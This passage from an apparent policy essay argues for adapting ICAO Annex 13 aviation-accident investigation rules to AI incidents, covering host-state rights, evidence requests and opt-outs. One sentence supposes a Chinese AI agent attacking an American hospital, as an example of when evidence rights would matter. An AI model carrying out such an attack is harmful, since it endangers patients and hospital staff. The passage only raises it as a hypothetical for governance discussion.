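Host states also gain rights under the aviation rules, which may be the rules' main attraction for the United States. If these rules were adapted to AI, American officials could take part in an Australian-led investigation into an OpenAI agent and challenge the draft report. If a Chinese agent attacked an American hospital, the United States would have a right to evidence from China. Countries can opt out of parts of Annex 13 by notifying ICAO, and no one can force a government to hand over evidence. But the United States already accepts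 these rules when an American-built plane crashes abroad, so it would find it harder to argue that similar rules for AI amount to global control.
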